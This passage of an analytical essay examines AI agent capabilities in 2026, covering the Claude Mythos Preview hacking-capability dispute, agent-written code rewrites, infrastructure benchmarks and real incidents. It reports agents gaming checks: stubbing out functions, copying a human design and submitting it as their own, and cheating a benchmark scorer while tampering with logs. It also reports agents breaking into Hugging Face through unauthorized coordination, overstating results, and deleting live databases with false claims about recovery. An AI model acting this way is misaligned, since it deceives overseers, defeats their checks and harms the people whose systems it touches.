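Researchers could test this by training two copies of a model, each in a different harness, then testing both copies in both harnesses. If each copy did best in the harness it was trained in, the gain would come from the fit between model and harness. If one copy did better in both, its training would have taught it something general. In METR's rougher comparison, Opus 4.5 did no better in Claude Code, which Anthropic had tuned for its models, than in METR's plain loop, so the skill seems to carry over between harnesses when both offer a command line. METR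 thought it plausible that GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 made for Codex, would gain more from that harness, but doubted that its time horizon would more than double.

Over several years, developers have also built into models some of the help that the harness used to provide. In 2022, Yao and colleagues needed worked examples in the prompt to make a model alternate reasoning with actions, and developers now train models to do so. A coding agent in 2024 benefited from special commands for navigating a project, while later models can write their own. Researchers would therefore now attribute to the model some abilities that the same experiment would have led them to attribute to the harness in 2024.

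## What the dispute over Claude Mythos Preview shows

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the public. The company described a leap in the ability to find and exploit security flaws. Within days, others argued that far cheaper models could do much of the same work. Several outside groups have since tested the model or re-examined the results, so the dispute is a good case for comparing the views described so far.

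### Why Anthropic withheld it

Anthropic gave roughly 50 organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and Amazon Web Services, access to Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Mythos and Cybersecurity* by the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026). Under a programme called Project Glasswing, they were to use the model to find and repair flaws in important software. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's testing, explains why Anthropic restricted access. Mythos Preview had found unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers and had turned many of them into working attacks with little human guidance. Attackers could use the same skill, so Anthropic wanted defenders to have it first, although its formal safety policy did not require the restriction.

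One of the most quoted results came from CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks in which an agent reads a short description of a known flaw in an open-source program and has to reproduce it. Mythos Preview succeeded in 83% of the tasks on a single try, compared with 67% for Claude Opus 4.6, which was two months older. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) narrows that gap by giving Opus 4.6 an updated score of 74%. Epoch also found that about 5% of the descriptions were too vague, and suspects that the best models are already near the highest score the test allows. If so, CyberGym can't measure how far ahead of other models Mythos Preview was.

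A test on the Firefox browser is more informative. Opus 4.6 had found flaws in Firefox, which have since been repaired, but turned them into a working attack only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic made this a standard test, giving each model 250 attempts and half credit for partial control. Mythos Preview did far better than Opus 4.6. It could exploit four different flaws, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and not reliably.

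This is close to the fair test of continuity suggested earlier, and its result counts against the claim that little had changed. But Anthropic had removed some of the browser's normal defences, and almost all of Mythos Preview's successful attempts used the same two flaws, so they are not hundreds of separate achievements. Mythos Preview still led when Anthropic took out those two flaws.

### A company network with nobody defending it

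The UK government's AI Security Institute tested the model independently. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. The Institute also tested it on The Last Ones, a simulated company network where a complete attack takes 32 steps and, by the Institute's estimate, would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, doing so in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model.

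The rise from no complete attacks to three is less abrupt than it sounds, because Opus 4.6 had already completed 28 of the 32 steps in its best attempt, as *How good is Mythos?*, a sceptical analysis from May 2026, points out. The threshold view explains this quite well. If every step is equally hard and an attempt ends at the first error, Opus 4.6's average of 16 steps implies an error rate of about 4.7% per step, and Mythos's average of 22 implies about 2.4%. Halving the error rate in this way would raise the chance of completing all 32 steps from 22% to 46%. The actual completion rates were lower for both models, so the last steps may be harder than the rest, although ten attempts are too few to be sure.

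The improvement was still quick. In February, the Institute had estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could do was doubling every 4.7 months. Halving the error rate is roughly equivalent to one doubling in task length, and it took two months.

The range was also easier than a real company's network. It had no active defenders and few of the usual defensive tools, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. The Institute had given the model access to the network and told it to attack. The Institute concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to their network. The model failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which imitates industrial equipment, though it got stuck in the ordinary computer systems and never reached the industrial part.

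In May, the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a version of Mythos Preview from later in its development finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three. OpenAI's publicly available GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three. Both models were well above the earlier trend, but the Institute could not tell whether a faster trend had begun. Its shorter tasks had become too easy to measure the models properly, and only six of those tasks take a person eight hours or more.

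### Eight small models and one function

Newport argued for continuity by pointing out that Opus 4.6 had already found more than 500 unknown flaws. A start-up called AISLE made a more specific challenge. It sells a system for finding and repairing flaws, so it had a commercial interest in showing that the system matters more than the model. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, AISLE's founder, Stanislav Fort, gave small, cheap models flaws that Anthropic had featured in its announcement.

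The main example was a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, a free operating system. Fort gave eight models only the function that contained the flaw, told them that the function handled network data, and asked them to assess its security. Each model answered once, without tools. All eight found the flaw, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens. Results varied on a subtler flaw in OpenBSD, a related system. One model worked out the whole problem, while another declared the code robust.

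Giving a model the right function removes most of the search. In the earlier web-server example, this would be like showing it lines 10 to 12 of `shop.conf`, saying that the server rejects the file, and asking if anything looks wrong. Fort acknowledges this, and that some prompts also contained hints about what to consider. A critic in the discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared the task to telling a needle from a single straw instead of finding it in a haystack.

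The experiment also lacked a control at first, so it could not distinguish a model that recognized the flaws from one that called every function unsafe. After a reader raised the problem, Fort gave six of the models both the flawed function and the repaired one, three times each. They reported a flaw in all 18 trials of the flawed version, but also in 12 of the 18 trials of the repaired version.

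Mistakes like these matter much more in a search. If a program had 10,000 functions, ten of them flawed, a model that caught every flaw but also raised a false alarm on two thirds of the sound functions would produce ten correct reports and about 6,660 wrong ones. A real scan would probably raise fewer false alarms, because repaired code looks more like flawed code than most code does. But the original result of eight out of eight is weak evidence that these models could find flaws by themselves.

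### AISLE's reply

Fort answers that any sensible system first narrows the search and then gives the model a small piece of code with some context, much as the experiment did, rather than having it look at a whole operating system at once. He notes that Anthropic's own harness similarly had Claude rate each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain interesting flaws, and began with the highest-rated files.

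This reply is reasonable, but it holds only if the harness can do the narrowing without a much stronger model. Fort tested that about a week later. In *System Over Model*, he describes a simple scanner that goes through every file. A cheap model first writes a short briefing on each file, then looks for flaws with the briefing in its prompt, and finally reviews its own findings several times. During the review, the harness can search the rest of the code for a word or name, but it never runs anything.

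Three models took part in both experiments. In the second, they had to find the FreeBSD flaw in a file of 1,653 lines.

| Model | Found it in the single function | Cleared the repaired function | Found it in the whole file | Cleared the repaired file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

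The three models gave 14 correct answers out of 18 each time. With the scanner, they missed the flaw more often but raised fewer false alarms. They were also reading far more code, so the scanner did help. But its prompts were designed for that general type of flaw, and Fort already knew which file to test. The scanner could reliably detect only a handful of the 15 flaws that AISLE had found earlier in another program, OpenSSL.

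Fort then ran the scanner on the whole core of FreeBSD, about 35,000 files. It produced hundreds of findings, and his team used coding assistants to help examine the 30 or 40 most promising. Several were real, and FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed some of them. This is the best evidence for his position, since nobody had told the models where to look. Model use for all the scans and tests cost less than $100 in total, but that excludes the time of the reviewers, who did much of the work of separating real flaws from false ones.

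AISLE therefore made a decent case that finding flaws doesn't require a model like Mythos, but it did not show that small models can turn flaws into working attacks. Fort asked small models how someone might exploit the FreeBSD flaw, and some of the answers looked plausible, but he did not test them. He accepts that the inventive part of this work is where "Mythos-class capability genuinely separates" from the rest.

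### Five months ahead of which line?

Anthropic also reported a jump in general capability. It uses its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, based largely on internal tests, and its models' scores had been rising along a nearly straight line. According to the company's system card for Claude Opus 4.7, the line up to Opus 4.6 rises by about 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview sits 5.8 points above it. At the old rate, those extra points would have taken

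5.8 / 13.6 ≈ 0.43 years,

or about five months. The system card for Mythos Preview also compares the slope of the line before and after a bend, and finds it between 1.86 and 4.3 times as steep afterwards, depending on where the bend goes. The highest figure puts the bend at Opus 4.6, which leaves only two models to define the new slope. Anthropic warns that the error bars are large, because few of its tests were hard enough for Mythos Preview.

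The line also includes only Anthropic's models. *How good is Mythos?* estimated where Mythos Preview would fall on Epoch's public index, which covers every developer, and found it only one or two months ahead. In one of its estimates, the range included no lead. On a school mathematics competition, for example, Mythos Preview scored 97.6%, far above earlier Claude models. GPT-5.4 had already scored 95% in March, so part of what looked like a leap in AI was Anthropic catching up with a rival.

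The size of the lead also depends on the date used. Other models enter such charts on the day the public can use them, but Mythos Preview enters on the day it was announced. The public first got a model of this class, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June, and using that date would cut the lead on Anthropic's line from five months to about three. One could also argue for an earlier date, which would lengthen the lead, because Anthropic's staff had been using a version of Mythos Preview since 24 February.

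Opus 4.6 could already run commands and use tools, so none of this suggests that the ability to act caused the jump. Anthropic credits research advances by its staff but has not published the details. The staff told the company that earlier models had given them little help. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the extra points came from the model's greater size. The two explanations are compatible, since learning to train and use a larger model well can itself be a research advance.

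Opus 4.7 came out on 16 April, nine days after the announcement of Mythos Preview. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reports that the new model beat Opus 4.6 on several important tests. Opus 4.7 was about one point above the old trend line, which put it less than a month ahead of the trend. This fits Mowshowitz's explanation, but the release came too soon to show whether Mythos Preview was helping Anthropic build better models.

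The later record is less clear. Anthropic (2026) reports that Opus 4.8, released in May, did not go beyond Mythos Preview. Mythos 5, the version of Fable 5 for trusted partners, went beyond Mythos Preview in June. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 places Mythos 5 "on the expected trendline of improvement". A review of the next system card, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, puts Mythos 5.1 "right on its Mythos-era trend".

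These descriptions fit either a single jump in the line or a jump followed by a steeper rise. If the line jumped once and then rose at the old rate, Anthropic's index should have gained about 2 points in the two months between Mythos Preview and Mythos 5. At twice the old rate, it should have gained about 5, but error bars as large as Anthropic's could hide the difference. METR's assessment of Anthropic, described earlier, supports the steeper rise.

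### Where the experts parted

The announcement caused alarm well outside the security industry. The columnist Thomas Friedman called Anthropic's decision a "terrifying warning sign", and by May the White House was considering a formal government review of new models, according to The Star's *Is Anthropic's new AI really that scary?* (2026).

Many specialists were calmer. Peter Swire, who teaches cybersecurity at Georgia Tech and advised the Clinton and Obama administrations, called the announcement "a PR success, if nothing else". He told Scientific American that many professors in the field considered it "pretty much what was expected, and pretty much more of the same" (*What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model*). Isaac Evans, who runs the security company Semgrep, called the model "a real technical advance" but thought the wider reaction went beyond what anyone knew about its practical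 effects. He described a "communication gap between practitioners and policymakers" in The Star's *Analysis-Fears of unfettered hacking spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI model overstated* (2026).

The professors Swire described made a different objection from Evans's. They were judging the pace of progress, and better measurements could prove them wrong about that. Evans accepted the progress but doubted that it would carry over to real attacks, and no test on an undefended range could settle that question. Someone could agree with Evans and still think Anthropic was right to be careful.

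### What later tests settled

In June, Epoch AI produced a better measurement of the pace by combining about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can exploit flaws it has been told about. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval from 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The May analysis had found that Mythos Preview was less than one month ahead, and that GPT-5.5 was level with Mythos Preview or slightly ahead of it.

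The difference has two main causes. Some of the early results came from an older version of Mythos Preview, which was about as good as GPT-5.5, while Epoch focused on the version that Anthropic's partners received. The May analysis also treated CyberGym as its strongest evidence against a large jump, because the two models scored 83.1% and 81.8%. But if both scores were near the maximum possible, the models would nearly tie even if one was much better. Newer and harder tests separated them clearly, so the "more of the same" view underestimated the pace of progress in building attacks.

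Epoch could not say how large an advance Mythos Preview was in finding flaws. Project Glasswing offered up to $100 million in credits, so its members may have found more flaws because they searched more. In curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already examined, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch thinks the model's advantage lies more in judging which flaws are serious and raising fewer false alarms than in finding them.

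It links the second advantage to the model's skill at building attacks, since an attack that works proves that the flaw is real. Acting does seem to matter here. Fort's small models could only read the repaired code, and most of them reported a flaw that was no longer there. An agent that can test a suspected flaw on a copy of the program can check whether it is real.

Anthropic says that it did not deliberately train Claude Opus 5, released in July, on security tasks. The AI Security Institute still found the model about as capable as Mythos Preview on its ranges, and the model finished The Last Ones in eight of ten attempts. If Anthropic's account is right, general improvement was enough to produce most of the skill, which counts against a difference in kind. Mythos Preview's lead, which had alarmed governments in April, lasted only a few months before another Anthropic model roughly matched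 it.

Opus 5's results on the Firefox test also resemble a threshold when only complete attacks are counted. It built one in 52% of its attempts, nearly six times the 9% that Opus 4.8 managed two months earlier. The share of attempts that made at least partial progress rose by only about a quarter, from 69% to 87%. Mythos 5 remained well ahead at building complete attacks, with 88%.

The Institute has also begun to add the defences that its first ranges lacked. A newer range, Doing Life, resembles The Last Ones but runs antivirus software on every machine, disables older and weaker network protocols, and requires signed traffic. Nobody on the network was responding to the attack. As of July, no model had finished the range, but Mythos Preview reached step 21 of 23 and Opus 5 reached step 22, so these basic defences stopped the models only near the end.

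## Whether agents have changed what happens on live systems

Isaac Evans doubted that Mythos Preview's gains in tests would carry over to real attacks, and engineers can raise the same doubt about coding benchmarks. By late 2026, though, agents had rebuilt large, widely used programs, broken into a company's computers and deleted live databases. Each case raises the question of whether a person with an ordinary chatbot could have done the same as quickly and cheaply.

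### Two rewrites

Programmers long regarded rewriting a working program from scratch as a mistake, because it took months or years and often left users with much the same program. The programmer Joel Spolsky called it the worst strategic mistake a software company could make (Engineer's Codex, *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, 2026). In 2026 several companies did such rewrites, with agents writing most of the code.

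Bun is a tool for running and packaging JavaScript programs. Jarred Sumner wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers release memory by hand, and mistakes in doing so kept causing crashes. The Rust language catches many of these mistakes before the program runs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he moved the whole program to Rust in May.

He first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate typical pieces of Zig, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide. After a trial on three files, he started on all 1,448, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once. For each file, one copy wrote the translation, two others saw only the changes and were told to look for faults, and a fourth made the corrections. At their fastest, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, none of which worked yet. They then fixed about 16,000 compiler errors and then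 the failing tests, until Bun's whole test suite passed on all six platforms.

Sumner spent most of the 11 days watching this process and changing it when it went wrong. Early on, the agents kept undoing one another's unsaved work, so he banned the commands responsible in their instructions. Later, when he asked them to get the code to compile, some replaced difficult functions with empty stand-ins, so he told the reviewing agents to reject such workarounds. He also read much of the code and checked that the tests were running. The rewrite still introduced 19 known faults, all since repaired. Most came from lines that look the same in Zig and Rust but behave differently.

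GitHub's project was slower and more cautious. Stephen Toub of Microsoft, which owns GitHub, led the move of the Copilot runtime, the harness behind GitHub's coding agents, from TypeScript to Rust. In *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, Toub (2026) writes that a rewrite of this size was unaffordable before agents. His team replaced one component at a time in the version that customers were using, and shipped 135 releases during the migration. According to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026), the work went through 128 pull requests, proposed changes that others can review before they go into the shared code. The requests averaged more than 6,000 lines of new code each.

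GitHub advertised the result as the work of one engineer and a team of agents. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, considers this true only in a narrow sense, because Toub's teammates built the connections to other programming languages and reviewed the work, although no person read all of the new code.

| | Bun | Copilot runtime |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 535,496 lines of Zig | More than 800,000 lines of Rust |
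| Time | 11 days | About 14.5 weeks |
| Cost of running the models | About $165,000 | About $120,000 |
| People | One engineer supervising | One engineer leading, with about three weeks of his own time; teammates reviewing and building connections |
| Engineer's estimate without agents | Three engineers for about a year | A whole team for one or two years |

Both accounts come from people with an interest in the result. Anthropic owns Bun, employs Sumner and made the model he used, and Microsoft sells Copilot. The last row is also only their opinion. But the software exists and people use it. The programmer Willison (2026) found that his copy of Claude Code contained the number of a Bun version not yet publicly released, which supports Sumner's statement that Claude Code already runs on the Rust version.

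The same model could have supplied the same code through a chat window, but copying and pasting would have used up most of the labour that Sumner thinks he saved. His rewrite used about 78 billion input tokens, or about 780,000 calls if the average call contained 100,000 tokens. At 25 seconds per call, the time allowed for the administrator in the earlier web-server example, pasting would take about 5,400 hours, or more than two and a half years of full-time work. Even with a million tokens in every call, it would take over three months.

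### How much work people still do

Agents are unusually well suited to rewriting existing programs. Engineer's Codex points out that the old program serves as a specification that an agent can check its work against, although agents also tend to miss the old program's hidden behaviour. A new program has no existing version to copy, and nobody can run a test to find out what an app should do or how its screens should feel.

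Agents have also written new software on a similar scale. OpenAI describes a project that grew from an empty repository to about a million lines of code in five months. Three engineers directed Codex at first, and the agents' work was merged through roughly 1,500 pull requests. These figures measure output, though, and a million lines could be more than the product needed.

The record on older software is more mixed. Over ten months, Microsoft let a coding agent propose changes to the .NET runtime, a large and closely reviewed program that many other programs depend on. The maintainers accepted 535 of its 878 pull requests, or 61%. That count doesn't measure how well the accepted code worked later or what the computing cost. Danjou used an agent to move a smaller command-line tool to Rust and found that review limited how fast the work went, because the agent wrote code faster than people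 could check it.

Google DeepMind's figures from October 2026 show the same division of work across a whole company. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer them or contribute. That figure includes both changes where an engineer typed one sentence of guidance and changes where an engineer rewrote half the code. Bun's rewrite would fall within the 88%, even though Sumner wrote hardly any of the code, so AI can save a lot of labour even when people are involved in most changes.

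Measuring the time saved requires knowing how long the same work would have taken without AI. METR made this comparison in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly allowed or barred AI for each one. The developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed. They had expected it to make them 24% faster, and afterwards still believed it had made them about 20% faster. This is a good reason for caution about engineers' own estimates, including those of Sumner and Toub, though an error of that size would not explain the difference between 11 days and a year.

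METR repeated the study with newer models, and its *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that these do speed developers up materially. It gives no single figure because the method had stopped working well. Some developers declined to take part, or left out certain tasks, because they did not want to work without AI.

METR can underestimate the time AI saves if developers keep some tasks out of its study. Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 25%, but if the developer leaves out the first five, METR measures a saving of zero. Developers had also begun to run several agents at once. If three tasks each take 40 minutes side by side, the developer records two hours of work in 40 minutes of real time. This change in habits is evidence that agents had altered how developers work, and it would be hard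 to work that way with a chatbot that needs someone to paste every command.

### Failures on real infrastructure

Two tests from late 2026 used the software used to train and run AI models, with tasks taken from real projects. Agents could not change a live system in either test, but both tests show where an unsupervised agent goes wrong.

*InfraDev* (Deng, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 36 changes that developers had made to three such programs. A typical change touched 17 files and 1,818 lines, and many had to run across several graphics processors. Agents had two and a half hours to make each change from a written description. The best model, GPT-6 Sol, fully succeeded on 14 of the 36 tasks (38.9%).

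However, it passed 78.8% of the individual tests, and the other five models passed between 74% and 83%. An almost finished change can still crash a training program, so a modest rise in the share of tests passed could look like a sudden jump in the number of tasks finished.

Deng and colleagues also wrote hidden tests to catch errors that the projects' own tests missed. Of 102 submissions that passed all the projects' tests, 33 failed the hidden ones. The most common errors were structural. In 48% of the submissions they examined, some of the code did not fit the program around it. Others gave the right answer but did not save memory or time as promised. The agents rarely noticed, because fewer than 2% of the checks they wrote for themselves measured resource use. Similarly, 13 of the human developers' 15 original changes meant to improve performance came with no test of whether they did.

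Complete descriptions also made a large difference. Deng and colleagues gave two of the models the developers' original descriptions of 19 changes, which left out details that the tests relied on, and neither model completed any of them. With full descriptions, the same two models completed ten and eight. Someone therefore had to specify exactly what was wanted before an agent could deliver it, and in ordinary work this falls to a person who knows the project.

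In *Infrathon*, Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) had six models work as agents on 25 pieces of AI infrastructure, trying to make each one run faster or use less memory within 12 or 24 hours. In 135 of the 150 runs, the agent improved on its best result during the second half of its time. On one task, Claude Opus 5.5 had to compress the data that a video model keeps in memory. The best human design shrank the data by a factor of about 6.8, while Claude's shrank it by a factor of almost 20, with better picture quality.

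The agents failed in three ways. Some broke the rules of the task while passing its visible tests. Claude, for example, downloaded part of the human design at an early stage of the compression task and submitted it as its own, and a reviewing model rejected the submission. Other agents tested the wrong code. Alibaba's Qwen model compared 20 versions of a program before finding that all the trials had run the same stored copy. Agents also stopped too soon. A model called GLM declared one task complete, then improved its score by another 25% when the harness prompted it to continue.

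These patterns fit the rewrites better than the low InfraDev score might suggest. Each InfraDev agent had hours, one attempt and no supervisor, while Sumner had days, a huge test suite and reviewing agents, and he stepped in when his agents replaced code with empty stand-ins. Neither study tested the strongest model available in November, so the scores probably understate what agents could do by then.

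A person passing on a chatbot's actions by hand could almost have kept up with a single Infrathon run. The runs averaged about 1,355 actions, some of them only messages. At 25 seconds per action, passing them on would take about nine and a half hours, spread over a run of 12 to 24 hours. The result could have been the same, but someone would have had to work at night. Doing this for all 150 runs would have taken one person about 35 weeks of full-time work.

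### An espionage campaign with few people in it

The best-known real attack using agents predates Mythos. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic said that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The group succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work, while people made four to six important decisions in each campaign.

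Claude also overstated its results. It sometimes reported passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check its claims. The account comes from the company whose product they misused, and some security researchers complained that it included few technical details they could use to confirm it.

State hackers have long carried out such campaigns without AI, so enough skilled operators using a chatbot could have produced the same break-ins. The agent's speed and cost are harder to match. Anthropic said that Claude, at its busiest, made thousands of requests, often several per second, which is faster than anyone could have typed them. If people did 10 to 20% of the work and the rest took no time, Amdahl's law would allow a campaign to run five to ten times as fast, or the same staff to run five to ten campaigns at once. That is an upper limit, and checking Claude's false claims would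 lower it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill, when the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. No one had told them to attack it. According to The Decoder, OpenAI initially reported that the agents did this to steal the benchmark's solutions.

Two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done, focusing on the week from 7 to 13 July. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had used an unauthorized message board. Within four hours they had found a way to cheat on the whole benchmark. They then worked together for days to make the scoring program accept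 the cheats, and some tried to tamper with its logs.

noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* puts the number of messages at more than 70,000 and the number of agents that joined the attack at about 700. It also gives a different motive from OpenAI's first account: the investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked. Their evidence had limits. About 7% of the transcripts they examined were spoofed, so a record of what an agent did could itself be false. OpenAI also controlled the investigators' access, although their own statement, which beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reprints, says that OpenAI made no unmarked redactions that mattered to their conclusions.

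The consequences went beyond Hugging Face. OpenAI said that on 19 July five agents used other agents' work to run commands on its own research computers and change the settings of the evaluation. California sued the company in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. METR had already documented dozens of other cases of agents misbehaving at the major AI companies, according to The Decoder, though few people outside those companies can judge how serious they were.

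A team of human hackers with chatbots might have broken into the same platform. But if all 70,000 messages fell within the week, the agents exchanged about seven a minute, day and night, and a human team would have needed a large staff to match that rate. More importantly, the people on that team would have had to decide to attack another company for a test score, and anyone copying commands from a chat window could have asked why a benchmark required them. OpenAI's agents did not need anyone's agreement, so removing the person who typed the commands changed what happened as well as how fast.

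### A feared attack that had not arrived

An estimated 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. On 21 October 2026, its developers released emergency patches for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found the flaws with help from OpenAI and Google models, as The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). News of the flaws had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers would use AI to exploit them before website owners could install the patches.

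According to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026), the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable. But SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) found that there were still no reports of mass attacks.

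In the first days after the release, the precautions people took for fear of AI-assisted attacks disrupted major websites more visibly than the attacks did. Five quiet days count against the assumption that a serious flaw and capable models lead to mass attacks almost immediately. They do not show that the fear was wrong, because attackers may wait or go unnoticed, and the precautions may have worked.

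AI's known contribution was to help find the flaws. A security expert could probably have done much of that by pasting parts of PHP into a chatbot, though someone would have had to pick out the right code, as in AISLE's first experiment. Attacking a large share of the world's websites by hand would be harder, but attackers automated such attacks with ordinary scripts long before agents existed.

### Counting agents

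GitHub's *Copilot*, an undated company post, says that more than 20 million developers use the product and that it contributes 1.2 million pull requests a month. The first number includes people who only accept suggestions as they type, so the second is a better measure of how much work people delegate. That is about one pull request a month for every 17 users, so either a small group delegated a lot or most users had not started to delegate whole changes. People could also produce this many pull requests by pasting code from a chatbot. If pasting added an hour to each, the extra work would occupy about 7,500 full-time workers, which would be expensive but is a very small number compared with 20 million developers.

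Website traffic is a much worse measure. In June 2026 the internet company Cloudflare put the automated share of web traffic at 57.5%. That figure counts every kind of bot, so it is not evidence that agents have overtaken people. Search engines have sent programs to read websites since the 1990s, and other programs compare prices, guess passwords or collect text for training AI. Most of these programs don't need a language model.

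The number of requests a program makes is also a poor measure of how much work it does. A simple script that checks the shop's website every minute makes 1,440 requests a day. The agent that repaired the shop's server requested one page, and its other commands would not appear in web traffic. An agent that works through a browser may be counted as a person. The figure could therefore rise or fall even if the use of agents stayed the same.

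Paid work is a more direct test. The *Remote Labor Index* (2025), by the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tested agents on 240 projects that freelancers had been paid to complete, in fields such as design, architecture and data analysis. In October 2025, the best agent delivered acceptable work on 2.5% of them. At METR's latest pace, time horizons have doubled about four times since, so the figure is a starting point rather than an estimate of what agents can do now. A freelancer with a chatbot would have done better than those agents, if only because many of the agents handed in incomplete or damaged files that anyone would have rejected on opening them.

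### Deleted databases

Agents working on live systems sometimes destroy data. In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was testing Replit's coding assistant when it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The assistant wrongly told him that the data could not be recovered.

Early in 2026, Alexey Grigorev, who runs an online school for data engineers, was using Claude Code to move a website. The agent worked from an outdated description of his servers and deleted the school's live systems, including two and a half years of students' work. The automatic backups disappeared too. Amazon, which hosted the site, restored the data about a day later, as Grigorev explains in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS* (2026).

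The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Amazon's coding agent Kiro had decided to delete and recreate part of a live system, causing a 13-hour interruption to a service that shows customers their costs. Amazon blamed an engineer whose permissions were too broad, and said the same thing could have happened with any tool.

Amazon has a point. In 2017 an engineer at the software company GitLab deleted a live database by typing a command on the wrong server, with no AI involved. In each of these three cases, a person could have pasted in the same damaging commands from a chatbot, and the earlier experiment in which most testers approved a dangerous command suggests that some people would have. Nobody has counted such accidents well enough to say whether agents cause more of them per task than people do. But the agents did face fewer obstacles to running a command than a person using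 a chatbot would have. In response to the accidents, Grigorev now runs destructive commands himself, and Amazon requires a second engineer to review access to live systems.
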